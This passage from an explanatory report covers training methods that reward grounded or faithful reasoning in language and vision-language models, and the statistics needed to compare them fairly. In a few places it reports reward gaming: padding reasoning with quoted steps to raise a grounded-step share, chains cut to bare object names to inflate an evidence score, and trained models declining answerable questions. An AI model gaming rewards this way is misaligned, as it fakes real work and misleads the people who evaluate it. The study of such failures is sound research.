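A chain of thought can determine a model's answer and still get the facts wrong, as with the invented clause 7 in the lease example. A reward for process faithfulness would not penalise such errors. Other researchers have therefore trained models to write only steps that the supplied document or image supports. There is more reason to expect this training to raise accuracy, because a model that reads the evidence correctly should answer more questions correctly, as long as the evidence contains the answer.

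### A reward for grounded steps

Pham and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the sets of logic and Wikipedia questions from which they had built GRACE. They compared each untrained model with one trained by GRPO for its answers alone and one trained for both answers and grounding. The last version used this reward:

reward = format penalty + answer score + share of grounded steps.

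The format penalty is −1 if the reply lacks labelled steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match the reference. If the reference is "Stockholm Arlanda Airport" and the model writes "Arlanda Airport", both words are right but one is missing, so it scores 0.8. For the last term, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with four billion parameters labels each step as grounded or ungrounded.

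An example from GRACE shows the kind of step this reward discourages. The task was to name the main airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. According to the supplied passages, he started at the club IF Brommapojkarna, and a coach left that club for its "Stockholm rival", Hammarby. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly, but it identified the city partly from a fact that wasn't in the passages, that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. Annotators marked the step as ungrounded, although the fact is true. A model trained to avoid such steps could still infer the city from the phrase "Stockholm rival" and answer correctly.

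The table below gives average answer scores out of 100 for the two kinds of question, then the average share of grounded steps according to two larger models.

| Model | Training | Logic questions | Wikipedia questions | Grounded steps (Qwen judge) | Grounded steps (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
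| 1.7B | Answers and grounding | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and grounding | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answers only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answers and grounding | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training the smallest model only for correct answers more than doubled its score on the Wikipedia questions but made its steps less grounded. Adding the grounding reward reversed that decline and raised both task scores further. In all six comparisons, models trained with the grounding reward scored 0.4 to 3.3 points higher than those trained only for correct answers. So in this experiment, enforcing grounding did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it.

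The size of the improvement is less certain. Pham and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the six comparisons come from only three pairs of trained models. A difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with and without the grounding reward, both versions improved at the same pace for about the first 400 steps. The answers-only version then levelled off at an answer score of 0.62 to 0.64, while the version with the grounding reward reached 0.65 to 0.66. The grounding reward may help by letting the model keep learning from questions it already answers correctly. Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct, and the shares of grounded steps are 100%, 75%, 75% and 50%. With the answer reward alone, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the grounding reward added, the best-grounded attempt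 gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4.

The gains in grounding need more caution than the gains in task scores, because the judges overlap with the three models that labelled the reward model's training data. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was also a labeller. The other labellers were another Qwen3.5 model and a Gemma 4 model, and the second judge is also from the Gemma 4 family. Training may therefore have taught the models to write steps that models from these families rate highly, including some that a person would reject. The task scores don't have this problem, because they depend on reference answers.

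A model could also raise its share of grounded steps without removing any ungrounded ones. If one of its four steps is ungrounded, adding four steps that only quote the document raises the share from 75% to 87.5%. Both the reward and the judges' scores use this share, so neither would show the padding.

### Learning when to decline

A model that must stay within its documents also needs a way to respond when they don't contain the answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to ground their steps and to say "I don't know" when a document is missing. It used three sets of Wikipedia questions. The documents contained all the necessary evidence for half of the test and only some of it for the other half, where the correct response was to decline.

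Their method, also called FaithRL, changes the outcome reward and the way training assigns credit to individual steps. The outcome reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it was right a share x of the time and wrong a share y of the time, then

- a correct answer, or a correct refusal, earns +y;
- refusing a question that the documents could answer earns 0;
- a wrong answer earns −x.

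Suppose a model was right 60% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and declined the rest. FaithRL's outcome reward then gives 0.2 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. On an answerable question, an attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 0.2p − 0.6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%. An ordinary correctness reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess with some chance of success is better than declining. FaithRL's outcome reward should therefore make a model decline more often, even without supervision of its steps.

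For the steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model checks each sentence against a list of the facts needed for the answer. Let V be 1 if the sentence relies only on those facts and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO first calculates the advantage A for the whole attempt, as usual. The method then multiplies the learning signal for each sentence by

V + α(1 − V) if A is positive,

(1 − V) + αV if A is zero or negative.

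In the main experiments, α is set to 0, so training reinforces only the supported sentences in a successful attempt and penalises only the unsupported ones in an unsuccessful attempt. For example, one question requires the facts that Freddie Mercury wrote "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" and that he died in 1991. A sentence about his career with Queen earns no credit, even if it is true, because it states neither fact. The checker identifies which facts a sentence uses but does not test whether its logic is valid.

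Gui and colleagues report that the Llama model averaged 84.3% correctness, compared with 80.7% after ordinary GRPO. The Qwen model averaged 82.4%, compared with 82.8% after ordinary GRPO. These averages give equal weight to answering correctly and declining correctly, so they can hide a loss on the questions that have answers. The next table shows the two separately, averaged over the three question sets.

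| Model | Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 56.2% | 29.1% | 14.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FaithRL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% |
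| Qwen2.5 7B | FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% |

FaithRL was less accurate than GRPO on answerable questions, by 1.8 to 11.7 points across both models and all three question sets. The largest loss was for Qwen on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where it declined to answer 37% of the questions it could have answered. But both models invented fewer answers when the evidence was missing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions their documents cannot answer and how much harm a wrong answer does.

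The paper's main score heavily favours this exchange. For Qwen, a one-point drop in wrong answers raises the score as much as a gain of about 4.2 points in correct answers. Gui and colleagues prove that maximising their outcome reward maximises this score, so the method's high ranking on it is not surprising.

The outcome reward alone encourages models to decline to answer, so the loss in accuracy on answerable questions may not come from grounding the steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained Qwen with each part of the method by itself.

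| Outcome reward | Credit for individual steps | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correctness | No | 78.2% | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary correctness | Yes | 71.3% | 84.3% | 77.8% |
| FaithRL's | No | 68.6% | 91.1% | 79.8% |
| FaithRL's | Yes | 70.7% | 94.1% | 82.4% |

Step-level credit lowered average correctness by 5 points with the ordinary reward but raised it by 2.6 points with FaithRL's reward, where both kinds of question improved. When the researchers varied α with FaithRL's reward, from no step-level credit (α = 1) to the strictest version (α = 0), average correctness went from 79.8% to 79.5%, 80.4%, 81.1% and 82.4%. This fairly steady rise makes the gain less likely to be chance, but it doesn't explain why step-level credit lowered correctness with the ordinary reward. Testing only one of the two outcome rewards would have given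 a misleading answer about how grounding affects accuracy.

TruthRL, a simpler method that doesn't check any steps, performed nearly as well as FaithRL. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With the Llama model, it got 78.8% of the answerable questions right and 9.7% wrong, slightly better than FaithRL on both measures. FaithRL did better on the unanswerable questions, declining 91.7% of them compared with 83.5% for TruthRL.

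FaithRL raised the share of supported sentences in Qwen's reasoning chains from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, as measured by its own checker. GRPO and TruthRL barely changed that share. FaithRL also did better than GRPO on maths problems, although neither model had trained on maths in this experiment. It scored 86.9% on GSM8K to GRPO's 72.3%, and 53.6% on MATH500 to GRPO's 46.6%. Gui and colleagues don't include the untrained model in that comparison, so part of the gap could come from GRPO having damaged the model's maths more than FaithRL did.

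### Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Grounding is harder to check in an image than in a document, because there is no sentence to compare a step with. A vision-language model can also answer many questions about images without relying much on the image itself. If someone asks how many wheels a car has, "four" is usually right. *Evidence-RL* (2026) presents a training method that tests whether an answer depends on the relevant part of the image.

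Suppose the question is about the wheels. The method blanks out the region that probably contains the evidence by replacing the model's internal representation of it with an average of its surroundings. It then measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

s(region) = log p(answer, given the full image) − log p(answer, given the image with that region blanked).

It does the same for several other regions of similar size and calculates an evidence margin,

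m = tanh[(s(evidence region) − mean s of the other regions) ÷ standard deviation of s for the other regions].

If blanking the wheels lowers the probability of the answer from 80% to 20%, while blanking any other region barely changes it, m is close to 1, whereas it is close to 0 if blanking each region has about the same effect. Existing labels for objects in the photos show where the evidence is, so nobody has to mark the relevant area for each question.

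The reward multiplies the correctness score c by a function of the margin and adds a small bonus:

reward = c × ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1m.

With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this gives the following rewards.

| Answer | Depends mainly on the evidence (m = 1) | Depends equally on all regions (m = 0) | Depends mainly on other regions (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
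| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Multiplying the two terms keeps a wrong answer's score low. In extreme cases, though, a correct answer that depends on the wrong part of the image scores lower than a wrong answer that depends on the right part. This could lower accuracy if the object labels often pointed to the wrong place.

The researchers compared this reward with correctness-only training on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same data and number of training steps. These are the average over nine benchmarks and the results on four of them.

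| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | Correctness and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 62.5% | 61.2% | 73.8% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 66.2% | 36.0% | 75.7% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 47.2% | 57.9% | 78.1% |
| VLMs Are Blind (simple shapes) | 46.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| SpatialEval (spatial reasoning) | 52.7% | 40.5% | 54.4% |

Training with the evidence reward beat correctness-only training on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 12.6 points. Across three runs with the evidence reward, the standard deviation was half a point or less on each benchmark.

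But correctness-only training made the model worse on five of the nine benchmarks and lowered its MMMU score by 30 points. Some of the evidence reward's 12.6-point advantage therefore comes from avoiding this damage, which a better-tuned correctness-only run might also have avoided.

The newer model's untrained scores also look low on some benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B, an older model in the same study, scored 72.9% on HallusionBench and 67.0% on VLMs Are Blind without extra training. If the newer model was losing points because of problems such as badly formatted answers, some of its gain could come from fixing those. The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy by only 1.3 points, and that of two older models by 4.6 and 5.9 points. None of the four models lost accuracy on any benchmark, but the researchers ran the correctness-only comparison on only one of them.

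This reward is calculated on the final answer, not the chain of thought, so a model could earn it in full by looking at the wheels and then describing them inaccurately. The researchers also tried calculating the margin over the reasoning text. That version earned more reward during training, and average accuracy was only slightly lower, at about 73.1%. But the model raised its average margin by leaving out connecting words. On counting tasks, its chains shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, little more than the names of objects, which left almost no reasoning to check.

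### Correcting what a model says it sees

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, worked on the written chain and did so without training. They distinguish perception steps, which describe the image, from reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from those descriptions. Only perception steps can misdescribe the image, so their method leaves the others alone:

1. The model writes a chain of thought.
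2. A second model, the detector, looks at the image and finds the first perception step that misdescribes it.
3. The original model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts to satisfy the detector.
4. It continues its reasoning from the corrected step, and the detector checks what follows.

Uppaal and colleagues report fewer unfaithful perception steps and equal or better accuracy across three benchmarks. They also compared detectors, using ThinkLite-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details.

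| Detector | Unfaithful perception steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Claude and the large Qwen model removed nearly the same share of unfaithful steps, yet accuracy rose by 4.7 points with Claude and fell by 3 with Qwen. These changes amount to 14 and 9 questions, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, the results don't suggest that better-grounded steps automatically lead to better answers.

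Claude may also have helped by giving the model extra information, as any detector does when it rejects a step. If the model writes that a door is open and the detector rejects that step, the model can infer that the door is closed without seeing it any better. A stronger detector gives better information, so part of the gain may come from Claude's own accuracy.

The unfaithfulness figures are based on judgments by Claude Sonnet 4, a model closely related to the most successful detector. Its judgments correlated strongly with those of human annotators on which steps describe the image (0.93), but less strongly on whether those descriptions were faithful (0.69).

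### What separates the gains from the losses

Combining accuracy and faithfulness rewards on images has also failed. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, training for accuracy raised benchmark scores but made the models' reasoning less faithful. Adding a faithfulness reward corrected this, but when the researchers also altered the training data to include misleading captions, the models came to rely on shortcuts.

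A reward for consistency cannot rule out a model that ignores the image. Suppose most captions in the altered data are false. A model could learn to reject every caption without looking at the image, then write a chain of reasoning that leads to that answer. The chain would be consistent and the answer often correct. The evidence margin is meant to catch this behaviour, because blanking the relevant part of the image would not change the answer.

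The researchers concluded that the base model's abilities limit what such a reward can achieve. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar limit. More than 90% of successful corrections took three attempts or fewer, and they suspect that in the remaining cases the model lacked the visual knowledge to describe the image correctly. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model benefits, since the smallest model in the GRACE experiment improved in both grounding and task scores. A strong model may have less to gain. The evidence reward helped Qwen3-VL-8B least, which was the most accurate of the four models before training.

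Whether the answer lies in the evidence seems to matter more. Gui and colleagues examined nearly 40,000 attempts by the Qwen model before FaithRL training. When the model used all the necessary facts, it answered correctly 72.9% of the time. When it used only those facts, it either answered correctly or declined to answer 89.5% of the time. After training, the figures were 91.2% and 96.1%. On questions like these, rewarding the use of evidence encourages nearly the same behavior as rewarding correct answers, so the two rewards are close to aligned, in Kaufmann and colleagues' terms.

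Grounding and accuracy conflict when the answer isn't in the document or image. Some questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, come with only a blank image. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. Qwen3.5-9B chose 20 tons before training with the evidence reward. Afterward, it replied that it couldn't tell from the image, which counted as wrong. A person would want the model's original answer. Training doesn't seem to have removed such knowledge in general, because accuracy on eight benchmarks without images fell by an average of only 0.27 points.

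To avoid this conflict, Pham and colleagues discarded more than half of the original logic questions. Many of the discarded questions ask what new fact would strengthen or weaken an argument, and a reasoning step restricted to the passage cannot introduce one. Their results therefore provide little evidence about tasks that require both a document and general knowledge, as many legal and medical questions do.

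The quality of the reward also matters, but it doesn't have to be perfect. On the difficult, human-labelled GRACE test set, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model the same size as the reward model had an F1 score of only 68.6 for judging steps, while the large judges scored 74.6 and 77.5. A reward of roughly that quality still improved the trained models.

The choice of what to reward may matter more than how accurately the reward measures it. Gui and colleagues also tested KnowRL and FSPO, two methods that reward factually correct reasoning. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average correctness was 2 to 7 points lower with KnowRL and 8 to 17 points lower with FSPO. With Qwen, FSPO did slightly worse than no training at all. Gui and colleagues argue that such rewards favour true but irrelevant statements. They were testing competitors to their own method, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

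The same caution applies to a comparison in *Evidence-RL* with PAPO, which rewards a model for behaving differently when the whole image is corrupted. On Qwen3.5-9B, this training produced repetitive loops. The model hit its 24,000-token limit in 58% of cases, and average accuracy fell to 41.1%. An earlier model trained with PAPO had gained 2.6 points over its starting point, so the idea can work. But any change to the image can affect a model's output, even one unrelated to the question. The evidence margin is more specific. When the researchers swapped the labelled object for a random one, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so a model would receive little reward for being sensitive to the wrong part of the image.

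## How to compare fairly, and what small or mixed accuracy changes can show

Enforcing faithful reasoning has often changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Measuring its effect therefore requires comparing two versions of a model that differ only in enforcement, on enough questions to distinguish a small loss from chance.

### What a fair comparison needs

A model trained for faithful reasoning should be compared with one trained only for correctness, on the same data and for just as long. Without that baseline, researchers may credit faithful reasoning with a gain that any further training would have produced. Qwen3 trained with REMUL, for example, was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the version trained only for correctness. Even that comparison was uneven, because both versions went through three rounds of reinforcement learning but only the REMUL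 version then had five rounds of fine-tuning on correct answers. With as much training, the correctness-only model might have been further ahead.

Both versions also need equal tuning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, could move scores on maths benchmarks by up to 15 percentage points. If a developer tunes the faithful model carefully but runs the baseline on default settings, the tuning could hide a real loss of accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature separately for each model and then keeping it the same across tasks.

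The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, is less definite. It recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but whether prompts and settings should match depends on the purpose of the test. Identical settings suit a test of one particular prompt, while a test of what each model can do requires settings that work well for that model. A reasonable compromise for testing enforcement is to give the versions with and without it the same number of tries at finding good settings, using questions that are not in the test.

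The two versions should also have equal computing power when they answer. If a system checks and revises its answer five times, the baseline should get about as many attempts and submit its most common answer. Length limits can also favour one version, because a model that runs out of space may never reach its answer. REMUL shortened Qwen3's replies by an average of about 5% on three benchmarks and lengthened them by 2.6% on the fourth. A tight limit would therefore have hurt the untrained model more on the first three and the REMUL-trained model more on the fourth.

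Comparisons have to count declined answers, because a system can avoid mistakes by doing nothing. *Why2Speak*, which tests assistants that decide when to speak in a group conversation, has an extreme example. When GPT-4o decided without written reasoning, it spoke at only 6.5% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but it never spoke when it should have. Speaking is right about 13% of the time, so an assistant with these error rates would make the correct decision 81% of the time without ever helping. Researchers can prevent this confusion by reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately, each as a share of all questions.

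A fair comparison also has to show that enforcement worked, using a measure that training did not reward. When the REMUL researchers trained Qwen3 directly on the hint test, it did worse on their other measures of faithfulness. REMUL's own reward came from agreement with listener models, so the hint test is a more independent check on it, as is legibility. The average legibility score, apparently rescaled to 100, was 94.1 for REMUL, 93.2 for the untrained model and 91.1 for the correctness-only model. These differences are modest, and the researchers give no margin of error.

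The test questions should require written reasoning, since otherwise changing the reasoning may not affect the answers. They should also leave room for scores to rise or fall. A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points, and a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose.

Researchers should train each version several times, because the same method can produce noticeably different models. In *Why2Speak*, runs with the same reward differed more from one another than the average results for the two rewards did.

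### How much of a difference could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. A model's score on the sample will usually miss its accuracy on the whole pool by a little, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that miss. For a score p on n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The four benchmarks in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* show how much n matters. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Qwen3 trained with REMUL answered 33.3% of 120 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 120), or 4.3 points. The untrained model scored 31.3%, with a similar standard error. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

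SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

or about 6 points. The gain of 2.0 points is only a third of that. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so these results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 14.

The same calculation for all four benchmarks gives the following differences, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | REMUL minus untrained model | REMUL minus correctness-only model | Standard error of each difference |
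|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 120 | +2.0 | −1.2 | about 6 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 3,259 | +3.1 | −2.6 | 1.2 |
| Murder mysteries | 250 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 4.2 |
| FOLIO | 202 | +2.0 | −0.5 | 4.2 |

Only the ZebraLogicBench differences are larger than chance would usually produce. REMUL's gain of 3.1 points over the untrained model is about 2.6 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time between two equally accurate models. Its loss of 2.6 points against the correctness-only model, the fairer baseline, is about 2.2 standard errors. The evidence for this loss is therefore nearly as strong as the evidence for the gain over the untrained model.

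Averaging the benchmarks makes the gain over the untrained model less certain. The average gain is 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The standard error is this large because the three small benchmarks count as much as the large one. Pooling all 3,831 questions gives a gain of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.1, but 85% of those questions are logic-grid puzzles.

The gains in faithfulness are uncertain too. The hint test uses only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer, about 1,250 on ZebraLogicBench. The share of acknowledged hints rose from 67.3% for the untrained model to 70.1% for REMUL, a gain of about 1.5 standard errors. The correctness-only model acknowledged 65.7%, about 2.3 standard errors below REMUL.

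These calculations are approximate, partly because the researchers probably averaged several attempts at each question, which reduces the error. A score of 31.3% on 120 questions works out to 37.6 correct answers, which is not a whole number. In an example by Miller where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, averaging can remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Removing that much would lower the error on BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 6 points to about 3.5, still well above the 2.0-point gain.

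Related questions increase the standard error. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading comprehension test, the standard error tripled. ZebraLogicBench may have the same problem if it asks several questions about each puzzle. If that made the standard error just 1.5 times as large, the gain of 3.1 points would be less than two standard errors.

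### Comparing the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, treating their scores as independent usually overstates the error in the difference between them. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. The same method works equally well for testing whether enforcing faithful reasoning has lowered a model's accuracy.

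Suppose a baseline and an enforced model answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results.

| | Enforced model correct | Enforced model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 740 | 60 |
| Baseline wrong | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Let b be the 60 answers that became wrong, c the 40 that became correct, and N the number of questions. Then

loss = (b − c) ÷ N,

flip rate f = (b + c) ÷ N,

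SE of the loss ≈ √(f ÷ N).

The flip rate is 10% and the standard error is √(0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 1 point, so the two-point loss is two standard errors. The formula for independent scores would give a standard error of 1.8 points and make the same loss look like noise.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided McNemar test. If enforcement had no effect on accuracy, each of the 100 changed answers would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of at least 60 losses would then be 2.8%. The 900 questions on which the models agree don't affect the test.

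The two accuracy figures alone aren't enough for this calculation, because scores of 80% and 78% could also come from 160 losses and 140 gains. The standard error would then be 1.7 points, and the difference could easily be chance. In the cases Kübler and colleagues studied, about 10% of answers typically switched between right and wrong, and models were right about half the time. In such cases, the formula for independent scores gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large. With paired data from several benchmarks, they showed that a drop of just 0.79 points was real.

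The REMUL paper reports only totals, so readers cannot calculate paired standard errors. If 20% of the ZebraLogicBench answers switched between correct and incorrect, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and both differences on that benchmark would exceed three standard errors. The same rate of switching on the 120 questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard would give a standard error of about 4 points.

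To make paired comparisons possible, researchers should publish each version's result on every question (correct, wrong or declined). They should also identify which questions share a passage or puzzle and which training run produced each answer. If a model attempts each question several times, they should average those attempts into one score per question before subtracting one version's score from the other's, because repeated attempts at the same question can't be treated as independent questions.

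Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller warns that it can change a model's average score as well as how much its answers vary. Kübler and colleagues add that, even at zero, tiny rounding differences between computers can make the same model give different answers.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

A conventional significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if the two models were equally accurate. With few questions, even a large loss of accuracy may not be surprising. If enforcement truly lowered accuracy by 5 points, a test on 120 questions with a standard error of 6 points would detect the loss only about one time in eight. The other seven times, researchers could accurately report "no significant difference" for a method that substantially lowers accuracy.

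A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, researchers choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. Then they test whether they can rule out a loss that large. If d is the enforced model's accuracy minus the baseline's, and Δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are

H₀: d ≤ −Δ (the loss is at least as large as the margin),

H₁: d > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin).

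As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, researchers can reject H₀ when the lower confidence limit for d is above −Δ. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, that limit is 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference. The invented results below use a margin, Δ, of 2 points.

| Observed difference | Standard error | Lower limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0 | −3.8 | A loss of 2 points or more is still possible |
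| −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.3 | Any loss is smaller than 2 points |
| −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.9 | There is a loss, but it is smaller than 2 points |

A conventional test would find no significant difference in the first two rows, but only the second supports a claim that enforcement lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the last row, accuracy has clearly fallen, but the enforced model is still non-inferior.

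Adapting Miller's formula for planning an experiment gives the number of questions required. If the true difference is zero,

n = (z_α + z_β)² × f ÷ Δ².

Here z_α is 1.645, which gives at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a loss as large as the margin. z_β is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of ruling out such a loss when enforcement does not change accuracy. With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 1 point, n = 6.18 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,200.

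| Loss to rule out | 10% of answers change correctness | 20% change correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 questions | 12,400 questions |
| 2 points | 1,550 questions | 3,100 questions |
| 5 points | 250 questions | 500 questions |

If enforcement actually lowers accuracy by half a point, ruling out a one-point loss takes four times as many questions, or about 25,000 at the lower flip rate.

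The flip rate may be higher than 10%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), researchers asked models the same 433 questions in Persian and English. Depending on the model, 13.6% to 19.6% of answers were correct in one language and wrong in the other. At those rates, the study could not reliably detect accuracy differences smaller than about 5 to 6 percentage points. Training a model to reason differently could change at least as many answers.

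This arithmetic also limits what we can conclude from the CoT Gradient experiment, in which the modified and ordinary training methods matched in accuracy on 1,000 maths problems. If the observed difference was exactly zero and the two methods differed in correctness on 10% of the problems, the result rules out a loss of more than 1.6 points. If they differed on 20%, the limit is 2.3 points. So the modified method may well not reduce accuracy, but it could also lower it by a point.

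All these figures apply to two particular trained models. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and researchers train each version r times, this variation adds 2s² ÷ r to the squared standard error. Suppose s is 1 point. With one run of each version, the standard error is at least 1.4 points, however many questions the test has. Ruling out a one-point loss with 80% power would take about 13 runs of each version, even with unlimited questions.

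The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result, because almost any method passes if the margin is wide enough. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, the researchers set a 2-point margin in advance. They recommend a smaller one where mistakes are especially serious. In *PRISM* (2026), the researchers tested a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion, after they had seen the main results. They therefore labelled the analysis exploratory and noted that nobody had shown a 7-point difference to be negligible.

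The mix of questions affects the margin too. Suppose both models correctly answer 800 easy questions, and enforcement lowers accuracy on 200 hard ones from 50% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. A developer might accept a two-point drop without realising that the model had lost a fifth of its correct answers on the hard questions, where people most need help.

To claim that a method improves faithfulness with little or no loss of accuracy, a developer has to show that accuracy is non-inferior and that faithfulness has improved. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* sets a similar standard for efficiency. A method must have a non-inferior outcome and clearly use less of at least one resource, such as computing time.

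### Reading mixed results

An average can stay level because opposite effects cancel out. If enforcement raises accuracy by 6 points on maths and lowers it by 6 on law, the average is unchanged, but a law firm would have good reason to avoid the model trained or run with enforcement. FaithRL's average also combined fewer correct answers on answerable questions with more correct refusals on unanswerable ones.

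Average accuracy can also rise because of unwanted behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines attempts to improve models on maths problems in several languages by altering their internal representation of language. The largest gains tended to occur where a model stopped replying in the language of the question. The paper therefore reports "joint accuracy", which counts only correct answers in the right language. The intervention with the highest ordinary accuracy was no longer ahead on this measure.

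A comparison can also measure the share of answers that are both correct and faithful. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 73%, but this share rises from 50% to 65%. A user who checks the reasoning before relying on an answer may prefer the less accurate model. Calculating the share requires judging the reasoning behind each answer, so a summary such as the area over the curve isn't enough.

When researchers test many benchmarks, some differences will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied a correction to a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring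 models were no longer significant.

REMUL's results cover two models and four benchmarks, so the simplest correction for making eight comparisons would require a p-value below 5% ÷ 8, or about 0.6%. On ZebraLogicBench, the formula for independent scores gives a p-value of 0.8% for Qwen3's gain over the untrained model and 3% for its loss against the correctness-only model. Neither is below that threshold, though both might be with paired data.

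The pattern across benchmarks is some further evidence. REMUL was less accurate than correctness-only training in seven of the eight combinations. If each result were an independent fair coin toss, at least seven losses would occur 3.5% of the time. But the results are not independent. Four of them came from a single trained Qwen3 model, so one unlucky training run could have lowered all four.

Selective reporting causes a similar problem, which readers usually can't detect. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that are all equally accurate, tests each with a standard error of 1 point, and publishes the best score. On average, that score will be about 1.5 points too high. The developer could avoid this by using one set of questions to choose a version and another to measure its reported accuracy.

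Published gains can shrink when models are retested. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition, one OpenRS model averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from.

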